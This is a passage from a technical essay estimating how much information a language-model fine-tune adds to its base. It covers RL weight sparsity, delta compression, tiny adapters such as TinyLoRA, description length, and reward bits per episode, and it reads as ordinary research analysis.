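At 3 bits per changed value, the exact delta of a typical RL fine-tune takes about 0.8 to 1.8 bits per parameter. This is close to what BitDelta uses for an approximation, and far less than the 8 to 11 bits of the lossless methods that repositories use. BitDelta would approximate such a delta poorly, missing 70 per cent of its squared size if 30 per cent of the weights changed by equal amounts.

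An exact copy also behaves like the original on every task, including those that nobody tested.

Recording which weights changed could take somewhat fewer bits than the table assumes, because the binary entropy treats the positions as random. Small weights change more easily than large ones, and anyone with the base model can see which weights are small. Different runs from the same starting model also tend to change the same weights. Zhu and colleagues compared five such runs, trained on different data. In the one layer they examined closely, 55 to 60 per cent of the weights that changed in at least one of two runs changed in both, depending on the matrix, compared with the 37 to 47 per cent expected by chance. With the figures for a typical matrix in that layer, knowing which weights changed in one run would reduce the bits needed to record the positions in another by only about 8 per cent.

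More importantly, RL often starts from a model that has already gone through SFT, and the estimates in the table apply only if that SFT model is public. Klear-Reasoner-8B, one of the models in Zhu's comparison, began as the public Qwen3-8B-Base. SFT changed 99.4 per cent of the weights, and RL then changed 30.5 per cent of the SFT model's weights. If the SFT model isn't public, the delta has to start from an earlier ancestor, as with Code Llama. It then includes the changes from both stages and is dense, so a file of 1 or 2 bits per parameter would have to be lossy.

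### Sparsity and the number format

One objection to these results is that the sparsity comes from the number format and not from RL. Both Miahi and Belilovsky and Zhu and colleagues credit Shenfeld and colleagues with the finding that it largely or entirely disappears when training uses 32-bit numbers throughout. Zhu and colleagues could also make most of it disappear by raising the learning rate, which pushes more updates past the rounding threshold. Hu and colleagues compared formats directly in one RL run of a 30-billion-parameter model. These are the shares of weights that changed at an update:

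| Format | Weights changed |
|---|---|
| FP32 (master copy) | 99.5% |
| FP16 (16 bits, 10 of them mantissa) | 2.4% |
| BF16 (16 bits, 7 of them mantissa) | 0.6% |
| FP8 (8 bits) | 0.07% |

The objection is largely right about what happens during training. Mukherjee and colleagues describe about 70 per cent of the parameters in one run as untouched throughout. But Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99 per cent of parameters had a non-zero gradient at each step, so the weights that seem untouched were probably receiving updates too small to show.

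Rounding can't be the whole explanation, because the SFT models in these comparisons were also stored in BF16, and nearly all their weights changed. Zhu and colleagues point out that RL software commonly accumulates updates in 32-bit numbers, so small updates in the same direction would eventually change the BF16 weight. They conclude that the pretrained model's structure also steers RL's visible changes towards particular parts of the matrices. The lower learning rate and the familiar training text probably contribute too.

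None of this affects the size of a BF16 copy, because the file has to reproduce only the BF16 weights, and a change that exists only in the master copy doesn't alter them. Miahi and Belilovsky confirmed that the compression still works with an FP32 master copy. In a run with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, more than 99.4 per cent of the BF16 weights stayed the same at each step. In this usual arrangement, the BF16 copy also generated the answers on which the rewards were based, so it lacks nothing that the model used to produce them.

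A model trained and run entirely in 32-bit numbers is a harder case because its computations use even the smallest weight changes, so rounding it to BF16 loses information. The loss is probably slight. Zhu and colleagues note that training at the higher precision did not improve task performance. An experiment by Mukherjee and colleagues also suggests that the changes lost in rounding contribute little. They repeated an RL run while freezing every weight that had ended the first run unchanged, and the resulting model scored 72.2 on Math500, against 69.8 for the original. Keeping the weights in 32-bit form would make an exact copy much larger, but someone content with a BF16 copy could round them first.

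## Updates trained to be small

Even with a good encoding, an exact copy of an RL fine-tune with 7 billion parameters takes up several hundred megabytes. Yet Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, report improving a model of that size at maths with an update of 26 bytes. They did this without compression, by letting training adjust only 13 numbers.

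### Copying a fine-tune or matching its scores

A compressed delta approximates a particular fine-tune, so if the approximation is good, the restored model also resembles that fine-tune on untested tasks. Training a small update from the base produces a different fine-tune. It may reach the same score on a maths test, but its training does not teach it the other model's tone, refusal habits or knowledge of other subjects.

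Compressing a fine-tune requires its weights and those of the base, whereas a small update can be trained without access to the existing fine-tune, using problems with a reward, or example answers.

Someone with that access could also distil the fine-tune into a small update, though the quality of the copy would depend on the training text. Liu and colleagues cut the delta of Llama 2-7B Chat to rank 128 and trained the two thin matrices to imitate the chat model. The GSM8K score fell from 17.82 to 11.83, but the MT-Bench grade for conversation rose from 5.68 to 5.85. They may have trained the matrices on the same web text as BitDelta's scales, which would contain little maths.

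The 26 bytes therefore show how small an update can be and still bring a model to a given maths score, but not how far anyone could compress an existing delta. The two sizes are the same only when the confidential model is itself a base plus an adapter, because the adapter is then the exact delta.

### LoRA, LoRA-XS and TinyLoRA

LoRA keeps a weight matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

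$$W' = W + AB$$

$A$ has $r$ columns and $B$ has $r$ rows, so training adjusts $r(d+k)$ numbers. Qwen2.5-7B has 196 large matrices, seven in each of its 28 layers. Adding up their rows and columns gives 2.52 million trained numbers at rank 1 and 80.7 million at rank 32. The rank-32 figure agrees with the 81 million in *How Low Can You Go* (Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues, 2026). The smallest possible LoRA adapter, at rank 1, still takes 5 megabytes.

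LoRA-XS gets around this limit by taking the thin matrices from the base itself. It computes the singular value decomposition of $W$, keeps the $r$ largest pieces $U\Sigma V^\top$, and inserts a small matrix $R$ with $r$ rows and $r$ columns:

$$W' = W + U \Sigma R V^\top$$

Training adjusts only $R$, which has $r^2$ entries however wide the model is. At rank 1, $R$ is a single number that strengthens or weakens the largest piece of $W$. If $R$ is 0.05, that piece grows by 5 per cent. Training then adjusts 196 numbers in the whole model, one for each matrix.

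TinyLoRA keeps the LoRA-XS formula, but it builds $R$ from $u$ fixed random matrices and trains only the number that multiplies each one:

$$R = v_1 P_1 + v_2 P_2 + \dots + v_u P_u$$

Morris and colleagues keep two pieces of each matrix in their main experiments, so every $P_i$ is a 2 by 2 matrix. With one trained number, $v = 0.1$, an example would be

$$R = 0.1 \times \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -1.2 \\ 0.3 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.05 & -0.12 \\ 0.03 & 0.08 \end{pmatrix}$$

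Training can make this change larger, smaller or negative, but can't alter its pattern. Several weight matrices can also share the same $v$, which brings the total of trained numbers below 196. A total of 13 is consistent with sharing each trained number among 16 matrices, since 196 divided by 16 rounds up to 13. The same rule gives the 16 trained numbers that Morris and colleagues use for a 3-billion-parameter model with 252 matrices.

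| Method | Trained numbers in Qwen2.5-7B | Size at 16 bits each | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 7.6 billion | 15.2 GB | 16 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 80.7 million | 161 MB | 0.17 |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 2.52 million | 5 MB | 0.005 |
| LoRA-XS, rank 8 | 12,544 | 25 kB | 0.00003 |
| LoRA-XS, rank 1 | 196 | 392 bytes | 0.0000004 |
| TinyLoRA, 16 matrices per number | 13 | 26 bytes | 0.00000003 |

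The last three sizes count only the trained values. A recipient can compute $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ from the public base and regenerate the random matrices from a seed, as with the positions in DARE. Kulkarni and colleagues still store the singular vectors with each adapter so that anyone can rebuild the adapter exactly on any hardware. The vectors make the file larger but contain nothing confidential, because they come from the public base.

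### Low rank before or after training

A LoRA adapter and a truncated delta have the same form, a pair of thin matrices, but the adapter can perform much better. Li and colleagues compared them at about the same size, 2 bits per parameter. They trained a rank-512 LoRA, with 1.04 billion numbers, on the dataset behind their Llama 3.1 8B maths model. The table gives average scores on GSM8K and MATH:

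| Model | Average score | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 4.0 | 0% |
| Full fine-tune, delta cut to low rank | 51.8 | 67% |
| LoRA | 62.1 | 82% |
| Full fine-tune, delta compressed with D-QRELO | 71.1 | 94% |
| Full fine-tune | 75.1 | 100% |

Truncation keeps the directions in which the weights changed most, which aren't necessarily the ones that matter most for the model's answers. It also can't adjust those directions to make up for the ones it drops. LoRA training works within the rank limit from the first step, so it can find the best update of that rank for the task.

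Truncation also did badly on GSM8K in Liu's tests of Llama 2-7B Chat, although those tests did not include LoRA for comparison. It kept more of the gain on TruthfulQA, 57 per cent at rank 16 and 78 per cent at rank 128, but BitDelta kept 94 per cent.

Li and colleagues conclude that fully fine-tuning a model and then compressing the update works better than training a LoRA. Their evidence is a single LoRA configuration. Its count of trained parameters matches adapters on only six of the seven large matrices in each layer, so one of the three MLP matrices probably had no adapter. Morris and colleagues cite *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) for the opposite finding, that LoRA can match full fine-tuning even at rank 1.

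The percentages also depend on the base score. Li's base scores 5.45 on GSM8K, but the same model scores 49.28 in *Benchmarking Post-Training Quantization in LLMs*, probably with a better prompt. With the higher baseline, LoRA's share of the GSM8K gain drops from 83 to 63 per cent and D-QRELO's from 95 to 90 per cent, but the order of the methods stays the same.

### Thirteen numbers and two baselines

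The same problem is much more serious in the 13-parameter result. Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a public chat model, with GRPO, an RL algorithm that has the model write several answers to each problem and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The model made three passes through the 7,500 GSM8K training problems, writing four answers per problem, and only an exactly correct final answer earned a reward. They tried seven learning rates at each update size and report the best, averaged over three runs.

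The model reached 91 per cent on GSM8K with 13 trained numbers and 95 per cent with 120. In the paper's text, the untrained model scores 76 per cent, so training 13 numbers added 15 points. In the main table, which covers a second experiment, the untrained model scores 88.2 and the 13-number version 91.8, a gain of under 4 points. Morris and colleagues don't explain the difference. They copied the 88.2 from another paper, *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025).

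SFT did far worse than RL at these sizes, scoring 83 per cent with 13 numbers and 84 per cent with 120. It worked best with at least a million. SFT with 13 numbers achieved about half of RL's gain when measured from the lower baseline, but made the model worse when measured from the higher one.

Morris and colleagues suggest that SFT needs more capacity because it trains the model to reproduce whole example answers, including wording that doesn't affect whether they are correct. A reward depends only on correctness. They add that SFT on the model's own answers might behave differently. This is plausible because this kind of SFT also left most weights unchanged in Mukherjee's experiments.

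The second experiment used 8,523 harder problems and six tests. Measured against the paper's own baseline, training 13 numbers produced 66 per cent of the average gain from full fine-tuning, and training 196 produced 87 per cent. The share varied widely between tests. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate problems from several sciences, training 13 numbers produced only 11 per cent of the gain.

Other models needed more trained numbers. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct reached 29 per cent of its average gain with 16 numbers and 80 per cent with 252. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had more to gain, reached 29 per cent with 196 numbers and 70 per cent with 392. Morris and colleagues found that larger models generally need fewer trained numbers. They suggest that a handful may be enough for many tasks in models with trillions of parameters, though they tested no models near that size.

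### Doubts about the starting model

Kulkarni and colleagues measured the untrained scores of both Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B, the pretrained model behind it. In this table, the first four columns of scores come from Morris and colleagues and the last two from Kulkarni and colleagues:

| Test | "Untrained Instruct" | 13 numbers | 196 numbers | Full training | Pretrained, measured | Instruct, measured |
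|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88.2 | 91.8 | 92.2 | 91.7 | 88.0 | 91.7 |
| MATH-500 | 64.6 | 74.6 | 76.6 | 78.2 | 64.0 | 75.4 |
| Minerva | 25.7 | 27.1 | 37.1 | 38.6 | 32.7 | 41.2 |
| OlympiadBench | 30.1 | 36.3 | 38.8 | 40.4 | 28.6 | 36.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 3.3 | 16.0 | 16.7 | 20.0 | 0.0 | 13.3 |
| AMC 2023 | 30.0 | 54.5 | 57.5 | 62.5 | 30.0 | 50.0 |
| Average | 40.3 | 50.1 | 53.2 | 55.2 | 40.6 | 51.4 |

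The scores that Morris and colleagues list for the untrained Instruct model are close to those of the pretrained model, except on Minerva. This suggests that they copied the wrong row, an easy mistake because *SimpleRL-Zoo* trains pretrained models. The scores for full training come from the same source, so they probably belong to the pretrained model too.

If the 13-number run started from the Instruct model, it produced no average gain, because that model already scores 51.4 in Kulkarni's tests without this training. The figures of 66 and 87 per cent would then be meaningless. If the run started from the pretrained model and only the label is wrong, the percentages are still valid.

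The first explanation looks more likely. When Kulkarni and colleagues trained the pretrained model with 16 numbers, its MATH-500 score rose from 64.0 to 67.7, far short of the 74.6 that Morris and colleagues report for 13 numbers. But the two groups set up TinyLoRA differently and allowed answers of different lengths, so settling the question would require a new run with its own measured baseline.

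### Searching for a few numbers

Kulkarni's paper also tests more broadly whether such small updates work, with 2,098 training runs across ten models from four families. Besides GRPO, it uses LlMBO, a gradient-free search method that is practical when there are only a few numbers to set.

LlMBO tries a setting of the numbers, has the model answer 256 training problems, and counts the correct answers. It fits a Gaussian process to all the counts so far. This is a statistical model that estimates the count for every untested setting and the uncertainty of that estimate. LlMBO uses these estimates to choose the next setting, searching near the best one found so far. It widens the search region after several improvements in a row and narrows it after repeated failures.

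At four numbers or fewer, LlMBO matched or beat GRPO on most of the models. The table shows the results for the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B. "Sampled" means that the model draws each token at random according to its probabilities. "Greedy" means that it always takes the most probable token. (LlMBO's sampled and greedy results come from separate searches, each for the highest score of that kind.)

| Trained numbers | GSM8K, sampled | GSM8K, greedy | MATH-500, sampled | MATH-500, greedy |
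|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.9 | 88.0 | 43.5 | 64.0 |
| 4, GRPO | +6.9 | −1.3 | +6.9 | +0.8 |
| 4, LlMBO | +9.8 | −1.4 | +10.3 | +2.4 |
| 256, GRPO | +15.6 | +0.2 | +16.9 | +3.1 |

An update of four numbers clearly has an effect, but mostly on the sampled scores. Before training, the model's greedy answers were already right much more often than its sampled ones. The small updates seem mainly to have made the model give those greedy answers more reliably when sampled, and hardly increased the number of problems it could solve greedily. Even on sampled answers, an update of 256 numbers achieved only 59 per cent of the MATH-500 gain from a LoRA with 81 million.

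On Llama 3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, training four or fewer numbers had little effect on GSM8K and MATH-500 scores. GRPO changed them by at most 1.9 points and LlMBO by at most 2.7. This was partly because the models solved only 1 to 3 per cent of the training problems early in training, compared with 42 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B. In at least 90 per cent of cases, all four answers to a problem got the same reward, which gives GRPO no training signal.

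The Instruct models gained almost nothing, and small gains would have been hard to find. At a success rate of 65 per cent, one round of 256 problems has a standard error of about 3 points. Kulkarni and colleagues estimate that distinguishing two settings that differ by 1 point would take about 61 rounds per setting, and a whole search has only about 497 rounds.

### What the base already knows

Morris and colleagues suggest that 13 numbers could be enough because the model may already have the knowledge it needs for the task, so that only the style of its answers has to change. Learning to write longer answers, for example, might take few parameters and is known to help with maths. In their runs, larger updates tended to produce both longer answers and higher rewards.

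Kulkarni and colleagues found that many of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's greedy GSM8K answers ended in a loop of repeated text. By training two numbers, LlMBO raised the model's score by 27 points from 41.5, partly by suppressing the loop. The update removed a fault that kept the model from using mathematical ability it already had.

Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025), in *Tina*, propose a similar explanation for larger adapters. They applied RL with LoRA to a public 1.5-billion-parameter distillation of DeepSeek-R1, and the results rivalled full-parameter RL from the same starting model. Their best model solved 13 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, up from 7 before training. They hypothesise that LoRA quickly adapts the format of the reasoning while largely preserving what the model knows.

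Tina's starting model had already learned to reason through SFT on R1's solutions, which produced an unusually large delta from its Qwen base. The small Tina adapter is useful only to someone who also has this distilled model. If the distilled model were confidential and only the Qwen base were public, an outsider would need the large delta too.

Morris and colleagues note that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. If so, a small update might help the model recall solutions instead of working them out, and we could infer little from its size about learning to reason. Llama models needed around ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen to reach the same performance. But one still reached 85 per cent on GSM8K with only 500 numbers, or a kilobyte, so Qwen's possible exposure to the problems can't fully explain why such small updates work.

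If an ability takes so few numbers to switch on, outsiders may be able to find it cheaply. The best Tina model cost about 9 dollars to train and evaluate. Anyone with the public base and suitable problems could run the same kind of training without access to a confidential model. A secret file of a few bytes would then be worth little, unless the problems or the reward were hard to obtain.

If a company trains a model on unpublished test results or customer records, the update has to hold these new facts, because the base can't already contain them. Twenty-six bytes can hold at most six random ten-digit phone numbers. None of these experiments tests this kind of learning, and Morris and colleagues limit their claim to maths. The usual way to teach a model new documents is to train it to predict their text, as in SFT, which did poorly with so few numbers. The size of a TinyLoRA update therefore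 doesn't show how large a file an outsider would need for such a fine-tune. The size of that file depends on how much of the training material was new to the base.

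## How much information a fine-tune contains

Each compression method gives a file size that is sufficient, but a better method might give a smaller one. The smallest size any method could reach depends on how much information the fine-tune contains beyond its base. Information theory defines this quantity precisely, but nobody can compute it exactly.

### The shortest possible file

The description length of a fine-tune given its base is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that turns the base's weights into the fine-tune's:

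$$K(W_{\text{fine}} \mid W_{\text{base}}) = \min_P \{\, \text{len}(P) : P(W_{\text{base}}) = W_{\text{fine}} \,\}$$

A lossless delta file plus its decompression software is one such program. The shortest one could be far smaller, because a short program can generate data that look random. For example, the positions that DARE keeps look like noise, and ordinary compression doesn't shrink them much, but they can all be regenerated from a seed of a few bytes.

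No general procedure can find the shortest program. Ruling out every shorter candidate would require knowing which ones ever finish running, and no algorithm can decide that for all programs. The size of any file that works is an upper bound on the description length, but failing to find a smaller file doesn't prove that none exists.

Random data, unlike skills, has a guaranteed minimum size, which follows from counting. There are fewer than $2^{N-20}$ files shorter than $N-20$ bits, so they can reproduce fewer than one in a million of the $2^N$ possible strings of $N$ bits. If a fine-tune can output $N$ random bits that the base doesn't contain, the file that turns the base into the fine-tune will almost certainly need about $N$ bits.

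*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) studies a related quantity, the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task using a given model. Only upper bounds are known for this quantity too, and some of them are very low. The three pretrained models tested scored between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the score of the largest, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2 per cent, and one of about 150 kilobytes raised it to 78.4 per cent. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the shortest useful programs contained a compressed prompt, longer ones contained training examples, and the longest contained adapters. Like the 13-number update, these programs only have to reach a score, not copy a fine-tune.

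### Training data as a compressed fine-tune

A training run is also a program that turns a base into a fine-tune. Someone who has the base and receives the training data, code, settings and random seeds can repeat the run and get the same weights. The description length is therefore at most the compressed size of the data plus a little for the rest, however large the delta is.

The model itself can compress the data. If it gives the next token a probability $p$, a technique called arithmetic coding can store that token in about $-\log_2 p$ bits. An expected token with a probability of one half takes 1 bit, and a surprising one with a probability of 1/1,024 takes 10. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, describe how a sender and a receiver can use this to transmit a fine-tune. Both start with the base and the prompts. The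 sender encodes the first answer using the base's predictions, and the receiver decodes it using the same predictions. Both then apply the same training step to their copies, and use the updated model for the next answer. By the end, both have the same fine-tune, and the sender has transmitted

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log_2 p_{i-1}(y_i \mid x_i) \text{ bits}$$

where $x_i$ is the prompt, $y_i$ is the answer and $p_{i-1}$ comes from the model after $i-1$ training steps. This sum is simply the training loss over the first pass through the data, in bits.

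*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company that works on fine-tuning, reports that language-model datasets usually have a loss of around 1 bit per token. This gives an estimate of the bound for the four maths models that Li and colleagues trained on 100,000 to 14 million examples. Assuming 300 tokens per solution, the smallest dataset compresses to about 4 MB and the largest to about 525 MB. The larger figure is 0.5 bits per parameter, a quarter of what D-QRELO used on its heavily trained models. The bound grows 140-fold from the smallest dataset to the largest, but the entropy that Li and colleagues measured in the deltas grew by only a tenth. Because this dataset is public, the file could name it instead of containing it.

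By the same reasoning, a measured bound can be very loose. In Vergara-Browne's tests of the 3-billion-parameter model SmolLM3, the GSM8K score kept rising until programs reached about $5 \times 10^{10}$ bits (6.2 GB), roughly the size of a full set of retrained weights. But the dataset for this task takes only $3 \times 10^7$ bits (under 4 MB), so a program that contained the dataset and repeated the training could produce those weights and be more than a thousand times smaller. Vergara-Browne and colleagues make a similar point about BitDelta, whose signs for a model of this size would take a hundred times as many bits as the dataset.

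A file of this kind takes little bandwidth to send but a lot of compute to open, because the receiver has to repeat the training. Rebuilding the exact weights also requires arithmetic that gives bit-for-bit identical results. Processors add long lists of numbers in parallel, and because each addition involves rounding, adding the numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. In supervised fine-tuning, small deviations would probably still lead to a similar model. Reinforcement learning is more sensitive to them, because if one token comes out differently, the rest of the answer may change too, and the reward in the file then belongs to an answer that the receiver's model did not generate.

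### One bit per token, one bit per episode

To explain when a small adapter should be enough, Thinking Machines Lab compares the information that training supplies with the information the adapter can store.

SFT supplies information with every token of every example answer. At about 1 bit per token, a 1,000-token answer supplies about 1,000 bits. The model needs to store at most this much to memorise the answer, and should need less to learn the underlying skill.

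The usual RL algorithms for language models, called policy-gradient methods, learn from whole episodes. An episode is one complete answer with one reward at the end. The update to the weights has the form

$$G = A \cdot \nabla \log p(\text{answer})$$

The first factor, the advantage $A$, measures how much better the reward was than expected. The second is the direction that would make the answer more likely. It depends only on the current weights and the answer, so a receiver with the same weights and random seed could generate the answer and compute the direction. Only $A$ depends on the reward, so one update can't contain more information about what the trainer rewards than $A$ does. If $A$ has one value for right answers and another for wrong ones, the limit is 1 bit, even if the answer has 10,000 tokens.

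Thinking Machines Lab also estimates that neural networks can store about 2 bits per parameter. In one of its experiments, a model wrote 32 answers to each of about 10,000 maths problems, for a total of about 320,000 episodes. At no more than one bit per episode, that is at most about 320,000 bits. The smallest LoRA adapter for Llama-3.1-8B, at rank 1, has about 3 million parameters, so it should have room for about 6 million bits.

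The experimental results are largely consistent with the argument. For SFT, Thinking Machines Lab trained adapters with ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, making one pass over two large collections of example answers. High-rank adapters learned as fast as full fine-tuning. Low-rank adapters kept up at first and then fell behind, and those with lower ranks fell behind earlier. After that, they kept learning, but more slowly.

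In RL, even rank-1 LoRA matched full fine-tuning for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K and MATH. Using Llama avoided the doubts about Qwen's pretraining data. Qwen3-8B-Base gave similar results on a larger and harder set of maths problems.

LoRA sometimes did worse than full fine-tuning for reasons other than capacity. With large batches, it did worse at every rank. Adapters on the attention matrices alone also did worse than adapters on the MLP matrices with about the same number of parameters. So a poor result from one adapter configuration is weak evidence that the fine-tune contains too much information for an adapter of that size.

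### A training run in 0.66 MB

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the most striking case. Its RL run had 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question:

$$10{,}400 \times 32 \times 16 \approx 5.3 \text{ million episodes}$$

At one bit per episode, the rewards for the whole run take 5.3 million bits, or about 0.66 MB. Thinking Machines Lab predicts from this that a low-rank LoRA could achieve the same results, but didn't test it on a model of that size.

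The 0.66 MB covers only the rewards. The receiver also needs the training code, the settings, the seeds and, above all, the questions. Assuming every question was new and took 100 tokens at 1 bit per token, the 332,800 questions would take about 4.2 MB, six times as much as the rewards. The file could replace the list of rewards with the correct answers and a program that checks the model's answers. The model's own answers make up nearly all the text in the run, but they take no space because the receiver regenerates them. This means generating 5.3 million long answers again on a model with 671 billion parameters.

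One bit per episode can also be an overestimate. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) points out that a right-or-wrong reward carries a full bit only when the model succeeds half the time. If it succeeds 90 per cent of the time, most rewards are predictable and the average reward carries 0.47 bits, which would reduce the list to 0.31 MB. If it never succeeds, the rewards carry no information and the model learns nothing.

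### Whether rewards can carry more

In GRPO, the advantage of a correct answer depends on how many others in its group were correct, so a single advantage can take many values and carry more than one bit. But the 16 rewards in a group determine all 16 advantages, so the group still carries at most 16 bits, and the total for R1-Zero doesn't change.

Some feedback contains more information than whether an answer is right or wrong. A 16-bit score for every answer would raise the limit for 5.3 million episodes to 85 million bits, or 10.6 MB. Scores for each step of an answer would raise it further. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a graded score. Thinking Machines Lab limits its claim to policy-gradient methods. An RL algorithm that trains the model to predict what it will observe, for instance, could learn much more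 from each episode.

Donoway and colleagues object on different grounds, arguing that a yes-or-no label can give a learner many bits if it rules out all but one of many possible rules. A single surprising label can do this. If only one of 1,024 equally likely rules predicts "yes", a "yes" carries 10 bits, but a "no" carries almost nothing, and the average is about 0.01 bits. They also write that a label can give a lot of information about the rule even when the label's entropy is small. This can't be true on average, because the mutual information between two quantities never exceeds the entropy of either. A list of 5.3 million right-or-wrong rewards always fits into 5.3 million bits, whatever the model learns from them.

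RL can improve a model a lot with very little information because the rewards concern only correctness and mostly select among things the base can already do. RL on answers of 10,000 tokens supplies at most 0.0001 bits per token, compared with about 3 bits per token late in pretraining by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's estimate, but the number of bits doesn't measure how useful they are. RL on a model with random weights would also have to teach it everything the base can already do, at the same low rate.

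### How much a parameter can store

The figure of 2 bits per parameter comes from *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2025). They measured how many synthetic facts a language model can learn, and found the same limit when they stored its weights in 8 bits each. The limit applies to long training, since models reached it after seeing each fact 1,000 times but reached only 1 bit per parameter after 100 times, as *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) notes.

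Other experiments have found different capacities. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random tokens and measured about 3.6 bits per parameter. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), a similar test on very small models gave only about 0.8. Capacity evidently depends on the model, the data and the training, so 2 bits per parameter is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

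All of these figures are for models trained from scratch. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (first titled *How Many Bits Can an Adapter Write?*), measured adapters on a frozen base. They drew sequences of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token takes 11 bits, so a sequence takes 704. If the trained model can encode a sequence in 300 bits, the adapter has stored 404 bits of it. Tan and colleagues increased the number of sequences until the total stopped rising. These are the results for a base with 2.2 million parameters:

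| What they trained | Trained numbers | Bits stored per trained number |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 2.2 million | 3.95 |
| LoRA on all matrices, rank 16 | 197,000 | 3.40 |
| LoRA on MLP matrices, rank 5 | 38,000 | 3.06 |
| LoRA on all matrices, rank 3 | 37,000 | 2.99 |
| LoRA on all matrices, rank 1 | 12,000 | 2.39 |
| LoRA on attention matrices, rank 8 | 37,000 | 2.03 |

Rank-1 adapters on two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per trained number. These figures were still rising when training ended, so the true capacities are somewhat higher. At 2 bits each, the roughly 40 million trained numbers in a rank-16 adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model could hold 10 MB of random data.

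Pretraining didn't help with this kind of storage. At first, an adapter on a base with random weights stored only 0.71 bits per trained number, because that base couldn't give any token a high probability. When Tan and colleagues also trained one number that scaled the base's outputs, the adapter stored 3.23 bits per trained number, more than the same adapter on a pretrained base. A public base can therefore greatly shorten the description of a skill it already partly has, but not of data unrelated to what it has learned.

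If full fine-tuning can store 2 to 4 bits per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model could memorise 2 to 4 GB of random data, and a 1 GB delta from the base model could not preserve all of it. Ordinary fine-tunes contain far less, since most training text is predictable and is used only a few times in training.

### What SFT and RL leave in the weights

Tan and colleagues then compared SFT with GRPO, using the same rank-4 adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and 2,000 three-digit addition problems. Accuracy rose from 77 per cent to about 94 per cent with both methods. They measured how many more bits each adapter saved on its training answers than on new ones, then subtracted the same difference for control adapters trained on other addition problems. By this measure, the SFT adapter stored about 193 bits specific to its examples, and the GRPO adapter about 57.

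That GRPO run generated 48,000 answers, so its rewards could have supplied up to 48,000 bits. The 57 bits exclude what the adapter learned about addition in general, but they suggest that little of the possible information was about individual examples. Similarly, the 26-byte maths update came from 90,000 rewarded answers but can hold only 208 bits.

The methods differed more on facts that the base model couldn't have learned. Tan and colleagues planted random codes in the training data of another task. SFT stored 92 per cent of the information in the two-digit codes and 60 per cent in the eight-digit ones. A single eight-digit code that appeared once left 4.5 of its 26.4 bits in the adapter, and one that appeared 16 times left 23.8. GRPO stored no information from codes of either length, because the model almost never produced a correct code and so was almost never rewarded for one. GRPO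 could still store answers that the model already produced often, as in the addition task.

These results come from one small model and two artificial tasks, but they suggest that an RL fine-tune may have a tiny description length if the rewards were simple and the questions aren't secret.

### Information that generalises

Some of the information in a training set improves predictions on new data, and some is useful only for reciting the training set. Donoway and colleagues try to isolate the useful part. They take the number of bits the sender has to transmit during the first pass, and subtract the number that the finished model would need for equally many new answers. The result is the excess description length:

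$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log_2 p_{i-1}(y_i \mid x_i) \; - \; n \cdot L_{\text{test}}$$

where $L_{\text{test}}$ is the finished model's average loss on new answers, in bits. Suppose (with invented numbers) that 1,000 answers take 1,500 bits to transmit and the finished model needs 0.5 bits for each new answer. The EDL is then 1,000 bits. With random labels, the model never gets better at predicting new ones, so the EDL should be about zero.

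The EDL is therefore a poor estimate of how large a leaked file would have to be. A model that has memorised 1,000 random codes has an EDL near zero, yet a faithful copy has to include the codes. The EDL is more useful for telling whether training elicited an ability that the base already had or taught one that it lacked. *Bits That Count* compares the two on tasks ranging from arithmetic to science questions, and finds that elicitation needs orders of magnitude less information than teaching. A few bits from a single example can sometimes elicit much of a model's maximum performance. Donoway and colleagues also report that a model first taught multiplication in another notation needed 10 to 100 times fewer bits to learn the later task, which supports a causal role for what the model had already learned.

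Their results suggest that an adapter sized by the rule of 2 bits per parameter can be too small. Adapters began to fall behind full fine-tuning when the EDL exceeded about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained parameter for elicitation, and about 1 bit for teaching. At the elicitation threshold, an ability with an EDL of 100,000 bits would take 1 to 10 million trained parameters to elicit, not the 50,000 that the rule gives. Thinking Machines Lab's rank-1 adapter had to absorb at most 0.1 bits of reward information per parameter in the 320,000-episode run. Its success shows that the adapter was large enough for that run, but doesn't test whether an adapter can absorb 2 bits per parameter.

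### From a bound to a working compressor

With the 14 per cent of changed weights that Mukherjee and colleagues counted, and 3 bits for each changed value, an exact delta for R1-Zero would take 1.0 bits per parameter, or about 84 GB. Under the assumptions above, the rewards and questions together contain about 5 MB of information, less than a ten-thousandth of the delta's size.

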